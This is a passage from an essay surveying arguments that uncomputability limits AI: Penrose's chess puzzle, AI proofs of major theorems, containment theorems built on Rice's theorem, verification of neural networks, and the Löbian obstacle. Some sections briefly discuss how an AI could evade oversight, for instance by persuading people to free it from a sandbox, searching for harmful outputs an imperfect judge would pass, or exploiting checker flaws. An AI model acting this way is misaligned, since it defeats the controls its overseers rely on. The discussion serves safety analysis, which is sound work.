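Guerzhoy suggests that repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. He also considers a repair based on the fact that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including algorithms that scramble information, which would make parts of human behaviour unlearnable. But if the data included the person's working, the learner could follow the steps. Without the working, failure would be as unsurprising as failing to predict messages in a secret code without the key. People also mostly use algorithms that somebody has already written down.

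A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods' built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits photographs. Perhaps no design suits human behaviour as a whole, but nobody has proved this. Guerzhoy has shown only that van Rooij and colleagues did not prove AGI infeasible, and he does not claim that it is feasible.

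His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, added an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the usual assumptions about which problems have no fast solution are wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. It is simpler to suppose that the problem was tractable, though the second option isn't contradictory, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened. The argument counts against the idea that complexity theory rules out every way of producing a mind. It isn't evidence that current methods will succeed, because evolution took billions of years and didn't learn from a table of situations and behaviours.

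Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to machines that behave like people. Programs can also learn from the results of their own actions, as Häggström's chess program does when it plays against itself. Such a program might become very good at achieving its goals while behaving less and less like a person, and it would then fail by Dr. Ingenia's standard.

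## What do AI's mathematical results say about the claim that insight is uncomputable?

Mathematical insight was Penrose's clearest example of thought that no program could reproduce. He also expected the difference to show in problems that people find easy and computers get wrong, and in March 2017 his new Penrose Institute published a chess position meant to be one. Since then, AI systems have produced original mathematics, including a proof that settled the problem many mathematicians considered the most important in their subject.

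### A chess position meant to defeat computers

In the position, White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. White moves first and has to avoid losing. According to Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, the Institute designed the position to be unsolvable for computers but fairly easy for people. A person might reason like this:

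1. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on one side of the board. None of them can move unless White captures a rook or pushes the most advanced white pawn.
2. Until then, Black can move only the bishops. All three are on dark squares, and a bishop never changes colour.
3. White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. If White's king stays on light squares too, the bishops can't attack it.
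4. White can therefore move the king around until each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw.

Chess programs, or engines, badly misjudged this position. After five minutes, Stockfish 8, one of the strongest, put Black ahead by the equivalent of 28 pawns. The Institute's director, James Tagg, reported that another engine, Fritz, still had the wrong answer after three-quarters of a billion calculations. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the Institute hoped to scan the brains of the fastest human solvers and capture the moment of insight.

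But an engine can misjudge who is winning and still choose good moves. ChessBase's co-founder, Frederic Friedel, expected engines playing White to hold the draw easily. In an explanation quoted by Futility Closet (2020), Penrose later agreed that strong programs "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they didn't understand the position. Some programs on low skill settings, playing Black, avoided repeating moves, gave away their bishops and eventually lost.

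Chess programmers were unimpressed by Penrose's puzzle. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, the programmer H. G. Muller suggested that a cheap hobbyist circuit board could solve it. A program would only have to check which pieces permanently block which others. That leaves three bishops against a king, which a computer can analyse completely in about a tenth of a second. Engines had no such check because their developers wanted them to win games, and positions like this almost never occur. In the same thread, Markoff proposed training a neural network on games that engines had evaluated as clearly won but that ended in draws.

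Google DeepMind researchers later tested AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, on 53 positions (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, *Diversifying AI*, 2023). The positions included the Institute's, another by Penrose, variations on both, and other blocked positions. To solve a position, the program had to judge correctly whether it was a win, a draw or a loss. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4 per cent. The researchers then let it start some of its practice games from these positions, without telling it the answers, and it solved 96 per cent.

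They also tested whether AlphaZero could apply what it had learned to new positions. It solved 88 per cent of positions it had not practised when it had practised others of the same types. But when they left the Institute's position and all its variations out of the practice set, it solved only 12 per cent of them. This gives Penrose some support, because a person who understands why one blocked position is a draw can usually see it in another that looks different, and AlphaZero mostly couldn't.

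Chess engines' failure to solve some positions doesn't support the claim that the ability to solve them is uncomputable. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program with unlimited time could work out the right result for each one. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the positions posed no "fundamental or incomputable problem", only the usual problems of exploring enough possibilities and coping with unfamiliar cases. Ordinary engines were also improving. Given twenty minutes a move, Stockfish 8 solved 32 per cent of the set and Stockfish 15 solved 57 per cent.

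Penrose was still using chess to make the point in 2020. He told Fink about symmetrical positions in which people do better than computers by thinking more abstractly (Fink 2020, *Roger Penrose's singular mind*). Fink added that machines without this ability were unlikely to surprise us with original insights.

### From Olympiad problems to research

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That score was enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Olympiad problems take ingenuity, but the people who set them already know that each has a fairly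 short solution, so solving them falls well short of research.

AI's work on Fermat's Last Theorem tested a different ability. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years and completed the proof with Richard Taylor in 1994. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version of the proof, which AI agents had written.

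Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the most popular system for checking proofs by computer. A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules. Proofs in journals leave out many steps that an expert reader can fill in. The agents had to fill in all of them, but the main ideas already existed, so this was not original discovery.

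De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list several other AI results from 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which set off a heated dispute over how much credit people deserved. In October it released hundreds more proofs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives the number as 377 and cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most came from a single prompt. For those, a person's contribution to finding the proof was largely to state the problem.

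### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one particular line. His hypothesis implies a limit on the error in an estimate of how many primes there are, which treats each whole number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

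On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released Lean code but no paper. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) counted 17.4 million lines of code.

Alpöge did much more than prompt Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student and guided Claude through months of work. In the announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he describes setting out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

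Nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them. Volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, spent a day checking them by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. **The statement is the right one.** A flawless proof of some other statement would be worthless. Experts had already examined how Mathlib expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
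2. **The code runs.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check mattered because Lean's kernel has had bugs, and Aaronson notes that some of them allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Two of the additional checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. On the day of the announcement, before the communities had reported, Aaronson expected the result to stand. He pointed out that mathematicians had never had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though they had retracted several without one.

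### What the results refute

Penrose's practical claim was that original mathematics requires something no program has. That claim is now false, because programs have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and in some cases for more than a century.

The Riemann proof alone doesn't rule out that the uncomputable insight came from Alpöge, since he chose the approach. But no human chose the approach for most of OpenAI's October results. If insight is needed only to decide which problem to work on, it plays a much smaller role in mathematics than Penrose thought.

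These models did learn from what human mathematicians had written. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But human mathematicians learn from the same books and papers, which did not contain the new proofs. If a program can turn existing mathematics into new mathematics by calculation, calculation is enough for at least this kind of originality.

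How far this extends beyond mathematics is less certain. Lean can check whether a program's attempted proof is correct, so the program can try repeatedly without a person's help. No such checker exists for legal arguments. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult" kind of mental work. That may be right, but the work people find hardest isn't necessarily the hardest for computers.

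### Why they don't refute the Gödelian argument

According to the Gödelian argument, for any program there is some truth that people can establish but the program would never prove. This is compatible with the program proving any number of difficult theorems, so no finite list of theorems can test the claim. A trivial program could print any such list, and the argument would still apply to that program.

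If a theorem has a Lean proof, a computer could in principle always have found one. A program could generate every possible piece of text, starting with the shortest, and have Lean check each one. It would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any insight. That search would take far longer than the age of the universe, so it is remarkable that somebody found the actual proof in months. The speed of the discovery is evidence about whether finding proofs is intractable, but not about whether it is uncomputable.

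The Riemann hypothesis does happen to be equivalent to the kind of statement Penrose's argument uses, namely that a certain computation never halts. In 2002 the American mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. We now know that a program that tests every n in turn and stops if the inequality fails would never stop.

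So an AI system helped establish a truth of the type that Penrose thought people recognise by insight. This doesn't contradict him, because his argument requires only that each program fail on at least one statement of this type.

We can say where one such failure would be. If we count only results that Lean accepts, Claude can never establish the Gödel sentence of Lean's logic, provided that logic is consistent. But to know that this sentence is true, a mathematician would have to know that the logic is consistent, which is the difficulty Putnam raised against Lucas. The same difficulty applies to the checkers used on the Riemann proof, because the proof that they never accept a false result assumes standard set theory, as mathematicians usually do.

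The AI results therefore don't change the Gödelian argument or its critics' objections to it. Anyone who found the argument convincing in 1994 can still find it convincing, but can no longer cite creative mathematics as something that computers visibly can't do.

### Cleverness without understanding

Penrose answers that today's systems have "artificial cleverness" rather than intelligence, because intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires consciousness. He had already made this distinction between performance and understanding when programs played his chess position to a draw. In the 2020 interview he doubted that machines would ever reach human-level general intelligence, and said his big concern was "that people will believe machines actually understand things".

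Penrose may be right that Claude is not conscious of anything. A correct proof doesn't settle that, just as perfect answers don't settle it in Searle's Chinese room. But answering that Claude lacks understanding weakens Penrose's argument in a way it wouldn't weaken Searle's, because Penrose expected the lack of understanding to limit what computers could do, most clearly in mathematics. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis through cleverness alone, Penrose needs another example of something that takes understanding.

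The best candidate may be explanation. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said the written argument was about 60,000 pages long and admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. He also wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the argument was probably unnecessary. We might think that someone who understood the proof well could leave out the unnecessary parts and tell us the main idea.

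That fairly describes what was missing in November 2026, but it is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Human mathematicians' first proofs are also often long and clumsy, and others spend years simplifying them. Nobody has given a reason why a program couldn't simplify them too.

### Whether a proof has to give people insight

De Toffoli and Duede base a different objection on this lack of explanation. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share it and gain insight from it. Ordinarily, people who doubt a theorem can go through the proof themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. Mathematicians have long regarded formal proofs, the kind Lean checks, as the ideal behind ordinary ones. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want a proof to do.

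They are right that something is lost, because a theorem that nobody understands does less for mathematics than one whose proof suggests new ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who set out the four questions that the Lean community checked, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wants his profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them.

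It doesn't follow that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, cites the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The definition doesn't mention people. Nesterov compares such proofs to neural networks that recognise cats. No human can explain what the networks' numbers mean, but everyone accepts that they are programs. He also admits that mathematicians never really wrote proofs in Hilbert's style and that it was "a convenient lie" to pretend their proofs were absolute.

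Both sides could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about which achievement to call a "proof". That choice doesn't matter much for the question of computability, because De Toffoli and Duede's requirement is about what human readers get from a proof, not what kind of process can produce one. If Claude or another program eventually rewrites the argument so that number theorists can follow it, the result will be a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard too.

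### Whether either answer bears on danger

Neither answer gives much reason to feel safer. Penrose's 1990 reassurance that computers would always remain subservient assumed that they couldn't do what people do with insight. If they can do some of it through cleverness, we have to worry about their cleverness. As with Searle's argument about motives, calling the ability cleverness rather than insight doesn't change what the system can do.

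De Toffoli and Duede describe a problem close to Wiener's fear that people would rely on machines whose workings they couldn't follow, though their argument isn't about danger. In mathematics we can manage without understanding, because a small program can check the result. We have no comparable check for most of what AI systems do, such as running a company's computer network or advising a government.

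Even in mathematics, people took precautions. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on a plain list of proof steps rather than on the original code, so that any malicious instructions hidden in the code could not interfere. They could take this precaution without deciding whether Claude understood the Riemann hypothesis.

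## Does uncomputability give a reason to worry about AI instead?

Marks argued in 2017 that computers will never take over, partly because no computer can solve the halting problem. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the same theorem to argue that nobody could reliably stop a superintelligence from doing harm. Marks treated the theorem as a limit on what an AI could do, while Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to the programs that people might use to check an AI. One clear advantage of their argument is that it doesn't require people to be exempt from the limit.

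### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalized the halting problem result. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Prints an even number for every input" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than a hundred lines" isn't, and a computer can check it by counting.

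The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker for some property.
2. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Since the property is non-trivial, some other program has it. Call that one Good.
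3. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program N that first runs M on w and ignores the result. If M finishes, N then does whatever Good would do with N's own input.
4. If M halts on w, N behaves exactly like Good, so it has the property. If M doesn't halt, N runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property.
5. The checker's answer about N therefore reveals whether M halts on w. No program can determine that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

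### A perfect checker for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues give a version of this proof for safety:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and input, it always stops and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, in isolation so that this part can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
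3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part.
4. So the checker's answer about HaltHarm reveals whether T halts, which is impossible in general.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. They define containing the machine as blocking any action that would do harm and allowing all others. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

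The proof rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. But a guard who read HaltHarm's code could refuse to run it without knowing whether T halts, because the second half of the program is an attack on people. If T would have run forever, the refusal was unnecessary but hurt nobody. A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless will never approve a harmful one. It will have to reject some harmless programs, which may be expensive but isn't catastrophic.

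Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this. They write that their result means "no single algorithm" can handle every case, and that in practice people would have to accept a small rate of error. The concession is missing from the first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and from some of the publicity. IMDEA Networks, one author's institute, said in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible". Alfonseca was more cautious. He told Yuan (2021) that people might never build even AGI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

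The assumption about running any program is also weaker than it looks. A web browser can run any program that a web page contains, but inside a barrier that limits what the program can access, so the browser's designers don't have to predict what each program will do. This kind of barrier would be less useful against a superintelligence that could persuade people outside to help it, a danger that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss. But that danger depends on people's judgement, and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

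### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A result from 2025 comes closer to Lucas and Penrose. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title, which they define strictly:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
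- It reasons at *human level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof adapts the one for the halting problem. A system A always gives some answer when asked whether a program will stop, and a program G runs A to check whether G itself will stop. If A answers that G will stop, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate A has to answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can work out that G stops, but A can't give that answer.

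Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that enter "harmful" states, and to problems with a time limit. For any limit, they construct a program, and people who trust A can prove in a few lines that it will not stop in time. A needs almost all of that time to reach the same answer. The difficulty therefore arises even when running time is limited.

They say they are not trying to show that humans can out-reason every AI. Their proof wouldn't support that conclusion, because the same argument works on people, as Whiteley's sentence about Lucas did. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, then does the opposite of whatever she predicts. To stay accurate, Alice has to decline to answer. Bob, who trusts her, knows that the program will stop, and so would a second computer that trusted her.

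The human solution also depends on trusting that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow that trust to rest on testing, in which case people have proved only that G stops *if* A is accurate. This is the condition Putnam identified in Lucas's argument. The practical effect on safety seems small. An honest system would have to answer "don't know" to some peculiar questions about itself.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

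The most sweeping of these results appeared in June 2026, in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He treats a safety requirement as a set of acceptable input-output behaviours, and assumes that an AGI can compute anything a Turing machine can and can rewrite itself without restriction. He first considers a system that doesn't change, and argues that no method of checking can do all of the following: never approve an unsafe system, approve every safe one, and finish in a reasonable time.

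That is right, but engineers can give up the second requirement. Gumbau Mezquita describes one way to do this, called proof-carrying code, in which the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking the proof is quick, but the AI can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long or too hard to find.

His second main theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next version will keep its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status when rewritten". He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

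This conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but we may only need a proof for the one we intend to run. Suppose a program is safe if it always stops and prints an even number, and the rewriting rule depends on what the program prints when its input is 0. If that number is divisible by 4, the next version adds 4 to every output, and otherwise it adds 1. The theorem applies to this rule because the rule can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. For example, if a program always prints 2, its next version prints 3. But if a program always prints 0, its later versions print 4, 8, 12 and so on, so it is easy to prove that it will always be safe, even though it never stops changing.

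Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AGI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to follow everything an AGI does must itself be an AGI and so need its own supervisor. This is a reasonable worry about supervisors that must judge an AI by watching its behaviour, but it doesn't apply to proof checkers, which can be very simple because the system being checked has to supply the proof. He accepts that people can in principle check any single, fixed, finite system, and that no general theorem can establish whether a particular system will ever go wrong.

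### Proofs about particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the main reply to all these arguments. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI can't be controlled, notes that the containment proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

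Alfonseca and colleagues gave an example that later came to support this reply. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that, among all those with a given number of states that eventually stop, writes the most symbols on a blank tape. No algorithm can find the busy beaver for every number of states, and in 2021 nobody knew it even for five. The best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about forty other machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if such tiny machines were this hard to analyse, a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the candidate was the winner. Its computer-checked proof covers all of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration had to invent several methods, since no single one works for every machine.

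Programs that people design to be understood are easier to verify. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements. Its best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues thought formal verification would be useless for superintelligence because it worked only for very restricted kinds of program.

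AI has since greatly reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by feeding it vast numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Such tests cover only the inputs tried, whereas Claude's proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes for 239 of the small test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By Rice's theorem, no program could do this for all software.

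As with the Riemann hypothesis, a separate program checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude to accept these results. An AI system can therefore produce verified software without being verified itself, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would choose such software over handwritten code.

However, the proofs show only that the test programs won't crash in a mathematical model of one kind of computer, not that the libraries do everything their users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what to prove. This is a much bigger problem for AI safety than for software libraries, because nobody has a precise definition of "does not harm people" like the one for "does not crash". Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that we have a precise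 definition of harm, so their theorem leaves out what may be the harder problem.

### Whether neural networks can be checked

Today's AI systems are mostly large neural networks, which nobody designed to be easy to verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that these networks nevertheless avoid the halting problem. A network of fixed size performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input, so it always stops. Because its inputs also have a fixed size, we could in principle try every input and check every output.

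A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶. Because that number is finite, checking the network is computable, but trying every input would take far too long. Cleverer methods can deal with whole regions of inputs at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one to verify networks for a system that keeps drones from colliding. They proved, for example, that a network would advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. But each network had only 300 artificial neurons, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers. The team also proved that checking networks of this type is NP-complete, so most experts expect that no fast method will work in all cases.

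Using a network repeatedly can also bring the halting problem back. A language model writes a text by running its network once for each word or part of a word, until it produces a marker that ends the text. It might never produce that marker, so developers set a maximum length. An AI agent runs the model in a further loop, acting and observing the results until it decides the task is complete. Melo and colleagues propose building a limit into this loop too, so that the whole system always stops. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking even one finite system can take impractically long. Melo and colleagues agree that their proposal makes safety decidable, but not necessarily practical to decide.

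They also suggest leaving the network unverified and having a separate program judge each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. If the judge is correct, the combined system is safe however strange the network is. This gets around both Rice's theorem and the enormous number of inputs, but somebody has to write the judge, and Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes applies to the judge as much as to the machine. An AI that could run a copy of an imperfect judge might also search for harmful outputs that the judge would accept, a danger that is clear without any theorem about uncomputability.

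So large networks can be checked in principle, because Rice's and Turing's undecidability results don't apply to them. The obstacles in practice are their size and our inability to say exactly what we want from them.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But we can be sure of some things about a system without predicting what it will do. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves, yet a programmer can prove that it will make only legal ones. An AI that designs a more capable successor would need this kind of assurance, because it would have little reason to build a successor whose decisions it could already predict.

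In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They imagined an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but is better at finding proofs. The agent would like to reason as follows:

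1. My successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever my successor does will be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T proves S. This follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "S is false" leads to a contradiction only if T proves S. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So adding "S is false" does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

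The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if T already proves the action safe without relying on that trust. It can't give blanket approval to proofs it hasn't seen. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, is closely related to the contradiction Chalmers found in a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency, and it would also affect a human who insisted on the same standard of proof.

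The obstacle arises only when the successor's safety depends on its proofs being true. If the successor's actions all pass through a simple filter, the agent may be able to prove in T that the filter works, just as the chess programmer can prove that every move will be legal. The agent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor would then need a weaker system than the one before, the reverse of the sequence of ever stronger systems in Lucas and Good's argument about minds. After enough generations, no weaker system would be left.

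Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions, which other researchers at MIRI developed. In one, the agent proves that things will be safe for some unspecified number of further steps, κ, and its successor has to guarantee safety for only κ − 1. Since nobody fixes the value of κ, every generation can use the same system, but each one guarantees slightly less than the last.

Simply letting agents trust themselves doesn't work either. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that has to press a button but can choose which day to do it. Each day it reasons that it can trust its future self to make sure the button gets pressed, so it puts off pressing it and never does.

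The most substantial later result used probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If the probabilities are treated as betting odds, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against them while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm assigns increasingly high probability to the claim that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very quickly. It also treats its own future probabilities as reliable. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it already gives the statement about that probability.

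Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm doesn't rely on a proof that it is right. In his reply to Penrose, Chalmers had suggested giving up the same kind of certainty. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it provides beliefs rather than a way of choosing actions. An agent based on it could have good reason to trust its successor but would have to act without a proof.

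## What replaced the claim of impossibility once large models succeeded?

Landgrebe and Smith still hold that no machine will ever match human intelligence, and Penrose still holds that computers lack understanding. But many of the best-known sceptics of AI risk in the 2020s have relied on other arguments. Some say that language models imitate text without understanding it, or that progress will soon stall. Others expect even very capable AI to change the world slowly, or object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Some people now use the older arguments about the limits of computation in the dispute over whether AI systems are conscious.

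### Text without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a program can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns which replies usually follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It can keep up the small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

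In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a name that stuck ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They wrote that a model stitches together sequences of words according to how words combine in its training data, "but without any reference to meaning". They still thought the models could do harm, and warned about energy use, prejudice in the training data, and people trusting fluent text that nobody had meant.

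Bender and Koller's impossibility argument applies to systems that learn from text alone, however large, and not to computers in general. It led them to expect such systems to fail in cases like the bear attack. When they gave GPT-2, a model of the time, a message about a bear and some sticks, its replies were useless. Later models answer such questions sensibly, because people have written enough about bears and sticks for the patterns in the text to produce good advice. Developers now also train many models on images, and by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

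An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a model trained only on sequences of symbols can learn more than which symbol tends to come next. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It chose legal moves about 9,999 times in 10,000, and the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

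Bender and Koller could still deny that the model understood Othello, because they define meaning partly by what a speaker intends to communicate. On that reading, calling a model a "stochastic parrot" is a claim about whether it understands, not about what it can do, much like Searle's claim about the Chinese room.

The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. In October 2026, *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio 2026) called it "an increasingly contested analogy" and pointed readers to new articles by Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the four people who coined it. When Aaronson announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, he put the parrots in his title as a joke.

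In the encyclopedia-style article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) maintains the wider doubt, calling it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. This is a weaker claim than Lucas's and Penrose's, because an unfounded assumption can still be true.

### Forecasts that progress will stall

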